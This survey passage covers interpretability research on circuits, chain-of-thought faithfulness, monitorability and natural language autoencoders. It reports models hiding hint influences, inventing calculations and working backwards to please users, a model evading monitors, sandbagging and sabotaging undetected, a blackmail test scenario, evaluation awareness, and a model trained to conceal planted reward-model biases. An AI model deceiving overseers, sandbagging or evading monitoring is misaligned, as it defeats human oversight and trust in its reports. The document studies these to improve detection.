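A better experiment can sometimes remove this kind of ambiguity, but in a language model it is hard to know which experiment to run. In this example, A and B were known from the start, whereas Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in GPT-2 small only after they knocked out the ordinary name movers.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tried a more realistic version to check that their methods could detect two mechanisms when there were two. They trained small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cue tokens. One cue signalled that the model should copy a word from the prompt, and the other that it should answer from a table it had memorised. In six of the trained models, removing attention heads damaged the copying but not the memorised answers, while removing MLPs damaged the memorised answers but not the copying.

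ACDC's circuits for the same rule shared 79 percent of their edges and worked equally well in place of one another. Circuits for different rules shared only 21 percent, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This makes it less likely that the copying study missed a large difference between rare and common words. But Bayat Makou and colleagues knew only roughly which parts each rule used, and they acknowledge that they did not test whether ACDC recovers a known set of edges, which would require building the edges in by hand.

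### The choice of examples

A discovery method averages over a dataset, and whoever assembles the dataset decides what counts as one task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show what happens when that decision is wrong. They score a circuit C by

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where m is the average logit difference between the right answer and an alternative, G is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A score of 1 matches the full model, and a score of 0 is no better than ablating everything.

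They mixed two unrelated tasks in equal parts. One was addition. In the other, the prompt listed which object was in which box, and the model had to name the object in one of them. These are the scores for Llama 3.1 8B, using circuits with 5 percent of the model's edges:

| Examples used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on objects |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Objects only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
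| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as the specialised ones. A reader could not tell from its scores that it contained two mechanisms. Ninety-eight percent of its edges came from one or both of the specialised circuits.

Even a single task can involve several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four standard tasks that changed the wording, complexity or subject matter, found a circuit for each variant, and tested it on the others. In only 43 of the 136 pairs of variants did each circuit work on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

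Bayat Makou and colleagues also saw some one-way transfer, which they attributed to their circuits for rare words being larger. Size can't explain it here, because every circuit had the same share of the model's edges. The mechanism seems to stay the same when the words become more or less common, but it may change when the question is about a different item. A circuit for the whole task may therefore describe a mechanism that the model didn't use to produce the particular answer someone wants explained. An attribution graph avoids this problem because it describes a single prompt, but it relies on a replacement model that may work differently from the original.

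### What a mechanistic explanation has to show

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating every explanation as a simpler model that has to answer questions about the original. Its error is

$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\Big[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\,S_e(q)\big)\Big]$$

where e is the explanation, q is a question such as "what would the output be if this head were silent?", and μ specifies which questions count and how much. The network's true answer is $q(\mathfrak{C})$, the explanation's answer is $S_e(q)$, and D measures the difference. Token attributions fit the same formula, with questions about changes to the input.

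Before claiming that an explanation is faithful, a researcher should state which outputs, prompts and interventions it covers. The prompts must include some that the model gets wrong, and the researcher should report those results separately from the average. An explanation meant to cover a whole task should still hold when wording and position change. If it doesn't, the researcher should narrow the claim to the prompts on which it works.

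The method that produced the explanation also needs testing. The researcher should run it several times and with other defensible settings, and report which parts of the explanation recur. The method should also do clearly worse on a randomised copy of the network. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing circuits over a range of sizes as well, since the gap between right and wrong answers can narrow just because the circuit has become worse at both.

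Several explanations may still remain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, together with the experiments that would narrow them down. Adding questions to μ can only shrink the set of perfect explanations, as setting A to 1 did in the two-node network.

Whether researchers need to narrow the set to one circuit depends on what they claim. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can be good enough for prediction and control without being unique. A developer who wants to stop GPT-2 small from choosing the wrong name after "gave a bone to" needs an intervention that works on new prompts, and can use any circuit that provides one. Someone who says that the model reached its answer by one route and not another is making a stronger claim and has to rule out the other route.

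## Written reasoning as evidence of how an output was produced

Many current models write out reasoning steps before they answer. Given the Dallas prompt, such a model might write "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin". This chain of thought seems to contain what token attributions leave out, because it includes intermediate steps and often an aim. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend monitoring it for "the intent to misbehave", though they warn that the opportunity to do so may be fragile.

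### Text that is also a cause

A chain of thought is output text like any other. Training made its words likely, and nothing in the procedure forces them to describe the activations behind them. But the model computes every later token partly from its own reasoning. For a question q, a chain of thought c and an answer a, the process is

$$c\sim p(c\mid q),\qquad a\sim p(a\mid q,c)$$

The model first draws the reasoning, c, from the probabilities it computes given the question, q. It then draws the answer, a, from the probabilities it computes given both q and c. Since q also appears in the second formula, something in the question can affect the answer without passing through the written steps. The first formula also doesn't specify how the model arrived at those steps. Written reasoning can therefore be a cause of the answer and still omit another cause, or give a false account of where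 one of its steps came from.

In one experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, the text a model wrote clearly affected what it wrote next. A user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to put together the first letters of some words, which spelled "bomb", and to explain how to make one. The attribution graph suggested that the model assembled the word letter by letter without combining the letters internally. Features for making a bomb became strongly active only after the model had written that phrase, and they then helped produce a refusal.

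### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers test whether a chain of thought omits an influence by adding one to the prompt. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that favours a particular option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C and argues for it without mentioning the professor, its chain of thought has left out something that affected the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models hints that pointed to wrong answers. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, an article about their study, the hints swayed the models but were frequently missing from their chains of thought.

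An answer can also change by chance when a model answers the same question again. Suppose 100 answers switch to the hinted option, and 10 would have switched without the hint. The hint accounts for about 90 of the switches, but nobody can tell which 90. These experiments are therefore better for estimating how often models omit an influence than for judging a single chain of thought.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) found the same behaviour in several families of models. Probes they trained on the models' activations could predict this kind of rationalising before a model had written any reasoning. That suggests the hint often has its effect early, and the model then writes reasoning to support a choice that is already likely. But the probes might have picked up something else about the question, such as its difficulty, that makes a model more likely to follow any hint.

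*Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models* reports that probes could identify the hinted option from Qwen2.5 7B's activations at the end of its reasoning. This is weaker evidence because the hint was in the prompt, and even a network with random weights can pass along information from its input.

Token attributions should do well on this problem because the hint is part of the prompt. Their scores could show that the hint influenced the output even when the written reasoning doesn't mention it.

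### Edits, cuts and second drafts

Other experiments test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes several designs that go back to work by Tamera Lanham and colleagues in 2023. The researcher either cuts the reasoning short and asks for an immediate answer, or edits the reasoning by inserting a mistake, removing some steps or paraphrasing it, and then checks whether the answer changes.

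In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that on many tasks, models' answers did not depend on their written reasoning. That same year, Gao changed an intermediate number in arithmetic problems by up to three, and some GPT models still reached the right result. These experiments refuted the idea that a model's answer depends only on its chain of thought. They are weaker evidence about today's models, which developers train to reason at length before answering.

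Both outcomes are also hard to interpret. If the answer stays the same after a mistake is planted in the text, the model may have ignored the text or corrected the mistake. If the answer changes, the text affected it but may still have been inaccurate, as when a model makes up an intermediate result and then calculates the answer from it.

Edited reasoning is also text that the model might never have written, which is the same problem that deletion causes in prompts. Resampling avoids this by keeping everything before a chosen sentence and having the model write many new versions of that sentence and everything after it. If 80 percent of the continuations reach the original answer when the sentence stays, but only 30 percent do when the model replaces it with one that means something different, the sentence had a large effect. If most of the replacements merely restate the original, the test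 provides little evidence about the sentence's effect.

Shen and colleagues use a smaller version of this idea. They replace one token, let the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and calculate

$$N=\lambda D^{\mathrm{sent}}+(1-\lambda)D^{\mathrm{traj}}$$

where $D^{\mathrm{sent}}$ is the change in the sentence's meaning, $D^{\mathrm{traj}}$ is the change in the model's predictions for what comes next, and λ sets the balance between them. A high N marks a token on which the rest of the reasoning depends. It doesn't show that the sentence is a true account of anything.

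Chen, Plaat and van Stein looked inside the model for evidence that its answer depends on its written reasoning. They recorded features while two Pythia models solved school maths problems with written reasoning, then copied a small set of those features into runs without it. This made the answer significantly more probable in the model with 2.8 billion parameters but had no reliable effect in the one with 70 million. Writing out its reasoning evidently changed the larger model's processing in a useful way. But the experiment copied activations rather than sentences, so the benefit may not have come from what the sentences said.

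### Calculated, invented and worked backwards

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to compare three chains of thought from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the first, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it computing the square root of 64, much as the written step implied.

The second required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. Lindsey and colleagues call this bullshitting, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for making claims without regard to their truth. They can't rule out that their method missed a calculation, such as favouring certain digits because cosines are often close to 1 or −1.

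The third chain of thought involved the same cosine, but the user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and gotten 4. After finding the cosine, the model's next step was to multiply it by 5. According to the graph, the model divided the user's 4 by that 5 to get 0.8, then wrote 0.8 as the value of the cosine. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the output away from 0.8.

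Lindsey and colleagues also changed the answer the user suggested. In the cosine problem, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new suggestion. In the square-root problem, the model always found that the square root of 64 is 8, whatever the user suggested.

This last test shows that the suggestion controlled the reasoning about the cosine, and it needs no access to the model's internals. The graph also shows the direction of the calculation. The model started from the final answer and divided, although the text presents the cosine first and then the multiplication. A token attribution for "0.8" would probably have given the user's "4" a high score, and a reader might have guessed the rest, but the scores would not have shown the division.

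The graph doesn't explain why the model used the suggestion at all, because the method freezes attention. Lindsey and colleagues also call the example somewhat artificial, since they already had a clear guess about what they would find. Working backwards from a suggestion describes how the model calculated its answer, but doesn't establish that the model aimed to please the user or hide what it had done.

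### Comparing circuits with written steps

Drawing and reading a graph for every chain of thought would take far too long. Shen and colleagues try to automate the comparison with a method called CIE-Scorer, which they tested on Llama 3.1 8B. It works as follows:

1. Split the chain of thought into sentences, and select a few tokens in each, favouring those where the model was uncertain and where a replacement would change what follows.
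2. Trace a small attribution graph for the selected tokens, and use a second neural network to compress it into a vector.
3. Make another vector for the sentence by averaging the model's activations over its tokens at one middle layer, then convert it to the same format.
4. Arrange each set of vectors as a graph of the whole chain of thought, linking each sentence to the next one and to later sentences with similar vectors.
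5. Measure the distance between the two graphs, and flag the reasoning as unfaithful if the distance exceeds a threshold.

The distance is

$$\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j,k,l}\Big[\alpha\big(A_1(i,j)-A_2(k,l)\big)^2+(1-\alpha)\,\lVert X_1(i)-X_2(k)\rVert^2\Big]\pi_{ik}\,\pi_{jl}$$

Here $X_1(i)$ is the vector for sentence i in the first graph, $A_1(i,j)$ is the strength of its link to sentence j, and $X_2$ and $A_2$ are the same quantities for the second graph. The table π matches sentences in one graph to sentences in the other, and the method looks for the matching with the smallest total difference. The weight α sets how much the links count compared with the vectors. Training makes the distance small for chains of thought that people labelled faithful and large for those labelled unfaithful.

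The tests covered logic, general knowledge, maths and biology. These are the lowest and highest accuracies over the four datasets:

| Method of detecting unfaithful reasoning | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.7–43.3 |
| Cutting the reasoning short | 35.2–72.4 |
| Removing steps | 36.7–72.4 |
| Inserting mistakes | 46.4–71.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 42.5–68.4 |
| A language model as judge | 52.9–73.7 |
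| CIE-Scorer | 69.0–78.0 |

*Agreement with human labels, from Shen and colleagues.*

CIE-Scorer had the highest accuracy on every dataset. The random baseline is puzzling, since random guessing should be right about half of the time, so small differences in the table deserve little weight. The circuit information seems to help, because the average accuracy of CIE-Scorer fell from 75.5 to 65.5 percent without the network that encodes the circuits.

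The labels are a more serious problem. People assigned them by looking for observable signs, such as steps that seem to justify a predetermined answer or that don't connect with the question. CIE-Scorer's accuracy therefore measures how often it agrees with readers' judgements. A fluent argument for a hinted option that never mentions the hint could easily be labelled "faithful", and a detector that correctly flagged it would be marked wrong. Planted hints would be a better test, because the researcher knows an influence is present without having to judge the text.

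A large distance also doesn't identify which sentence misreports the computation. Both sets of vectors come from inside the model, and the links between sentences are based on order and similarity rather than measured causes. The detector may also depend on the subject it was trained on. Shen and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, and in most cases where one of the two was maths, its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell to less than half its usual level.

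### Explaining an answer afterwards

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that when users ask a model to explain an answer it has already given, the response isn't an explanation. The model produces this response by running again and predicting more tokens. A real explanation of the mechanism would have to draw on the parameters, activations or training data behind the first output. Sarkar argues that if the model can't access these, its response can't reflect them. He calls such statements "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they supposedly describe.

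Sarkar's example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief with court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real and appeared in legal databases. Sarkar thinks such text can still help people evaluate an output. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula, for example, mainly needs to know what the formula does, not how the model produced it. He recommends that a system tell users it can't explain its own behaviour before it offers arguments for and against an answer.

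The lawyers' mistake supports the warning, but the claim of impossibility is too strong. When a model writes an explanation, its attention heads draw on activations at earlier positions, including those it used to produce the answer. In the rhyming experiment, activations at the line break carried a planned word forward in this way. Information about how the model produced an answer can therefore still be available to it, but experiments are needed to determine whether it can put that information into words.

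The results so far are discouraging. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two parallel calculations, but when Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. People explain addition this way, and the model had read many such explanations. In the hint experiments, researchers also found traces of the hint in activations when the written reasoning didn't mention it. Both are failures to report, but neither shows that a model could never learn to do better.

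Sarkar's argument applies best to explanations that come after the answer, since those can't have contributed to it. A chain of thought written before the answer can be part of the mechanism that produces it, even if the model has no insight into the rest of that mechanism. Similarly, a person who adds up a column of figures on paper leaves a useful record of the steps even if they know nothing about neurons.

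Sarkar contrasts self-explanations with LIME and SHAP, which he counts as explanations of the mechanism. But neither LIME nor SHAP can distinguish two mechanisms that always give the same outputs. Their advantage over self-explanations is that they measure the model, and others can repeat the measurement.

### Newer models can leave more unwritten

Safety teams rely on chains of thought to catch harmful behaviour, and for that purpose the text doesn't have to be faithful in every detail. A chain of thought could describe some arithmetic inaccurately and still reveal a plan to delete a log file. Monitorability is how well an observer, often another language model, can tell what a model is doing, such as whether it is about to cause harm. OpenAI measures monitorability with 13 evaluations in 24 environments.

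In March 2026 OpenAI described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". Six months later it released GPT-6 Astra, and the model's documentation reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models (quoted in The Stack, *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations undetected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without being noticed.

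OpenAI stresses that this evidence comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra encodes hidden reasoning in ordinary-looking text, which suggests that evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may behave better, but if the flags depended partly on written reasoning, some of the drop could be because it writes down less evidence of misbehaviour.

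A similar uncertainty affects OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which measured "metagaming", the company's term for reasoning about how a task would be graded or monitored. Six days after publication, OpenAI revised the section, titled "Verbalized Metagaming", to emphasise that it had measured only what the model wrote. A written plan to fool a grader is good evidence that the model had such a plan, especially if it then carries it out, but the absence of a written plan is much weaker evidence that there was none.

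Other organisations report similar changes. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

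*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes one of the institute's tests, in which GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing out any working. The problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Models tested earlier had managed problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes at most. A model with this ability may still write out its steps when it has the chance, but an investigator can no longer assume that it needed to. A step missing from the text is therefore weaker evidence that the step never happened.

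OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes part of the change to ordinary progress. It studies two abilities that make monitoring harder, which are reasoning without writing and controlling what the chain of thought contains. The first improves as a model's perplexity falls, that is, as the model becomes less uncertain about the next token of real text. The second can increase with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, and with training on text generated by other models. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects more evidence for the link with perplexity and wants every leading developer to publish its own figures.

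Some architectural changes also help models reason without writing. Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly to do more computation before it writes each token. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until models' reasoning steps became completely opaque to people.

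Training can also make a model's written reasoning easier to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because training had shortened it and in another because the model had learned to evade a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. In models without this problem, the written reasoning became more relevant to the final answer.

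This is promising for monitoring, but the reward is for information about the output, and reasoning can predict an output without revealing all its causes. For example, an argument for option C predicts the answer C very well, even if the model chose C because of a hint. One reason Lindsey gives for developing monitors that inspect the model's activations directly is that outputs and written reasoning may become less informative.

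## Reading beliefs and goals from internal activations

A model's written reasoning may not reveal whether it lied to a customer about a faulty product. But the model computes its answer from its activations, so a belief or goal that affected the answer should usually leave some trace in them. Researchers have built several tools that turn activations into something a person can read.

### Scores, words and answers

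A probe is a small classifier that gives an activation a score for one property. To build a probe for the belief that a conversation is a test, researchers would record activations on prompts labelled "test" or "not a test", train the probe to separate them, and check it on labelled prompts it had not seen. But the labels describe the prompts, and nobody can label what the model believed about them. A probe could classify every prompt correctly by responding to anything that differs between tests and ordinary use, such as multiple-choice formatting.

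The Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces, needs no labels and gives a ranked list of words. For each layer, researchers calculate how a small change to an activation would affect the model's final-layer activations at that position and later ones. They average the result over a thousand ordinary prompts and use it to translate a new activation:

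$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. "Norm" is a rescaling step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that the model uses to convert final activations into token scores. The top words are those that the activation would make the model more likely to write, now or later, on average across contexts. When researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the output.

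The lens finds only concepts that fit in a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* changes how the calculation passes backwards through the model, which gives clearer words in early layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present the J++ lens, which sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate average for each, and learns to ignore the noisy ones. They report that it finds intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, but describe the result as preliminary. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the original lens did worse than a simpler method that applies $W_U$ directly to earlier layers. That test computed its averages from at most 150 text sequences, so it is weak evidence against the lens.

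An activation oracle is a language model that receives an activation and answers a question about it, such as whether the model knows it is being evaluated. Researchers train it on activations from conversations in which an earlier instruction supplies the right answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained several oracles and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by 10 percent. The oracles also confidently made things up, as when one was asked about a request to bypass electronic locks and invented an explanation about memorable brand names. Because an oracle can use the question to guess a plausible answer, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer a method that doesn't involve asking questions.

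| Tool | What it produces | What researchers train or fit it on | What they check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | A score for one property | Labelled activations | Labels it has not seen |
| Jacobian lens | A ranked list of words | Ordinary prompts, without labels | Known intermediate steps, and interventions on the model |
| Activation oracle | An answer to a question | Questions whose answers are in the context | New questions with known answers |
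| Natural language autoencoder | A free description | Activations, after a start on written summaries | The original activation |

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two language models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make from copies of the model under study. Training repeats these steps:

1. Take an activation h from one layer of the model, typically about two-thirds of the way through.
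2. Give h to the first copy, the verbaliser, by putting it in place of one token's embedding in a fixed prompt. The verbaliser writes four or five short passages describing it.
3. Give only the description to the second copy, the reconstructor, which has just the layers up to the chosen one. It outputs a vector ĥ.
4. Measure the squared distance between h and ĥ. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce it, and use reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to small distances.

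The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A value of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect reconstruction. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their descriptions lost between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation.

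Two untrained copies would make little progress, because the verbaliser has never been given an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first have Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write down what a language model would probably be thinking about at the end of each. They train both copies on these summaries, which brings the variance explained to about 0.3 or 0.4. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to this initial style.

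The reconstruction objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### Editing a description to change the model

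Earlier experiments had found features for "rabbit" at a line break before Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote its rhyming line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same first line to Claude Opus 4.6, and the NLA's description of the line break also pointed to a rhyme with "rabbit". They rewrote the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's own activation:

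$$h\;\rightarrow\; h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\hat h_{\mathrm{edit}}-\hat h_{\mathrm{orig}}}{\lVert \hat h_{\mathrm{edit}}-\hat h_{\mathrm{orig}}\rVert}$$

where α sets the strength of the change. At sufficient strength the model stopped using "rabbit", and about half the time the edit worked as intended, with lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Other lines were garbled.

The edit shows that the state affects the output. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the new description contained the word "mouse", so the added vector might simply have made that word more likely. Their second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the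 description of one token in the system prompt and applied the difference at that token. The model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit did not change the words "odd" and "even".

This experiment comes closer to changing a belief and observing the resulting change in behaviour. But the result is fragile, since small changes to the prompt alter how often Opus 4.6 chooses even numbers, and the experiment didn't seem to work through Anthropic's public interface.

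### Tracing a fault to its source

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka", the only apparent cue, appeared in the prompt. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five conversations, each with a reply in a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the reply and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

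The model seemed to treat its users as if they secretly spoke another language, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data. They searched the data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. These examples are good confirmation because they exist independently of the NLA.

An NLA can point to a true cause, but an investigator might have thought of the same cause without one. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave two older Claude models a description of the fault and asked them to guess its cause. One model had the right answer among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and the other did in six of ten. The researchers got similar results for the three other cases they took from the NLA paper.

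Another case is more like the question about the faulty product. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model gave the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the tool's result. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. An attribution graph supported part of this account by showing that the model worked out an answer while reading the question and relied on it more than on the tool. The graph doesn't test whether the model planned to deceive. Since the descriptions lose part of every activation, their failure to mention a plan is only weak evidence that there was none.

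### False claims in fluent descriptions

NLAs often get facts wrong. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 NLA named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. According to Anthropic's figures, quoted in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, that NLA's claims were right 64 percent of the time about themes, 28 percent about named things and 24 percent about details. A claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading the descriptions for themes, treating them as hypotheses and confirming them by other methods.

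These error rates cover only claims about the model's input text, which anyone can check against that text. Claims about its internal reasoning can't be checked that way and could be wrong more often.

Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an NLA makes fewer errors in its descriptions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. One started from Claude's ordinary summaries and the other from summaries Claude had deliberately made false. They explained almost the same share of variance, 0.70 and 0.68, but 7.6 percent of the first NLA's claims were plausible, compared with 0.7 percent of the second's. Both usually quoted the last token correctly, and that part of the description may carry most of the information the reconstructor needs.

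A third NLA started from summaries that all ended with a call to destroy Carthage. Training removed that sentence early, because it took up space without helping the reconstructor. Training seems to remove useless text but keep false text that is useful. The experiments used a small model and few documents, and even the normal NLA was accurate far less often than Anthropic's, so the rates may not apply to larger models.

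Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims in the autoencoders' descriptions by adding a short final stage of training in which another model, the judge, rewards true claims and penalises false ones. This worked much better than using the judge throughout training, which made the descriptions vague. But it doesn't address the question of intent, because they told the judge to ignore claims about the inner state of the model being described, since it can't check them.

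### Picking out a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests the wrong thing. Suppose an NLA describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first half of the description identifies the state, and the second characterises it by what it does. If the first half already gives the reconstructor everything it needs, deleting the second half leaves the score unchanged. Replacing the second half with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would affect the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstructed vector, whether or not the claim was true.

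The other example uses the Dallas prompt again. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, and an idealised reconstructor might recover the same activation from either phrase. Only the first helps explain why the model then output "Austin". The experiment that replaced Texas with California was a real test of the explanation because the model could have failed to output "Sacramento".

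*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) found a similar gap in one published natural language autoencoder (NLA). The study used the NLA's reconstructor to judge which of two accounts better matched an activation. The true account was judged the better match in all 320 comparisons with accounts of activations from other conversations. When the alternative was a fluent account with a single false claim, the true account was judged the better match only 60.2 percent of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is hard to distinguish from chance. The false claims were about the conversation, which should be easier to get right than claims about the model's purposes.

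The objection applies to the reconstruction score, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues never treated a good score as proof. It is weaker against their experiments with edited descriptions. Šekrst and Geld accept that changing "rewarded" to "penalised" affected the model's choice, but say the altered state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain outputs. They suggest making the procedure a routine check. A clause has no support if editing it leaves the reconstruction unchanged. If the reconstruction changes, researchers can apply the difference to the model and see whether the model behaves as the clause implies.

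They also worry about how others will read the descriptions. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". A regulator who took that literally might treat a description as testimony, or the absence of an incriminating one as proof of innocence.

### Does the model believe it is being tested?

Safety tests are useful only if a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity to blackmail him. In the example that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe, the model declined, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But one NLA description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

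Nobody can observe the belief directly, so the researchers changed conditions that should strengthen or weaken it. They described 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and counted a response as aware if any description referred to an evaluation.

- Awareness exceeded 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. In a sample of 50 real coding sessions, the rate was 4 percent.
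- Adding a vector for "this is a test" to the model's activations raised the measure, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
- Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations they tried, though several of the differences were within the noise.

Šekrst and Geld reply that these experiments show only that some state differs between tests and real use. The results would be the same if that state encoded how artificial a prompt looks or the format of a benchmark.

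Their reply is strongest for the first and third experiments, where the prompts looked different. The second is somewhat better evidence that the model represents testing, because the vector came from comparing a prompt that stated the model was being tested with a matched prompt that didn't. But a model can represent the idea of a test without believing that one is under way. Both real coding sessions that the measure flagged were conversations about designing evaluations.

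Researchers could test whether an activation represents a belief that the model is being tested or only a response to formatting by using prompts whose appearance is misleading. For example, a student might paste an exam question into a chatbot, so that a real request looks artificial. A tester could also write a casual message but leave evidence elsewhere in the conversation that it is a test. If the activation represents a belief, it should track this evidence rather than the appearance of the prompt.

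During safety tests, the Jacobian lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing these representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. The representations therefore affected how the model acted, which a safety team would want to know even without settling whether to call them beliefs.

### Finding a goal that someone planted

Investigators' conclusions about a model can be checked only when the right answer is already known. Samuel Marks and colleagues created such a case with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a model's responses during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and scoring responses lower if they advise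 people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this.

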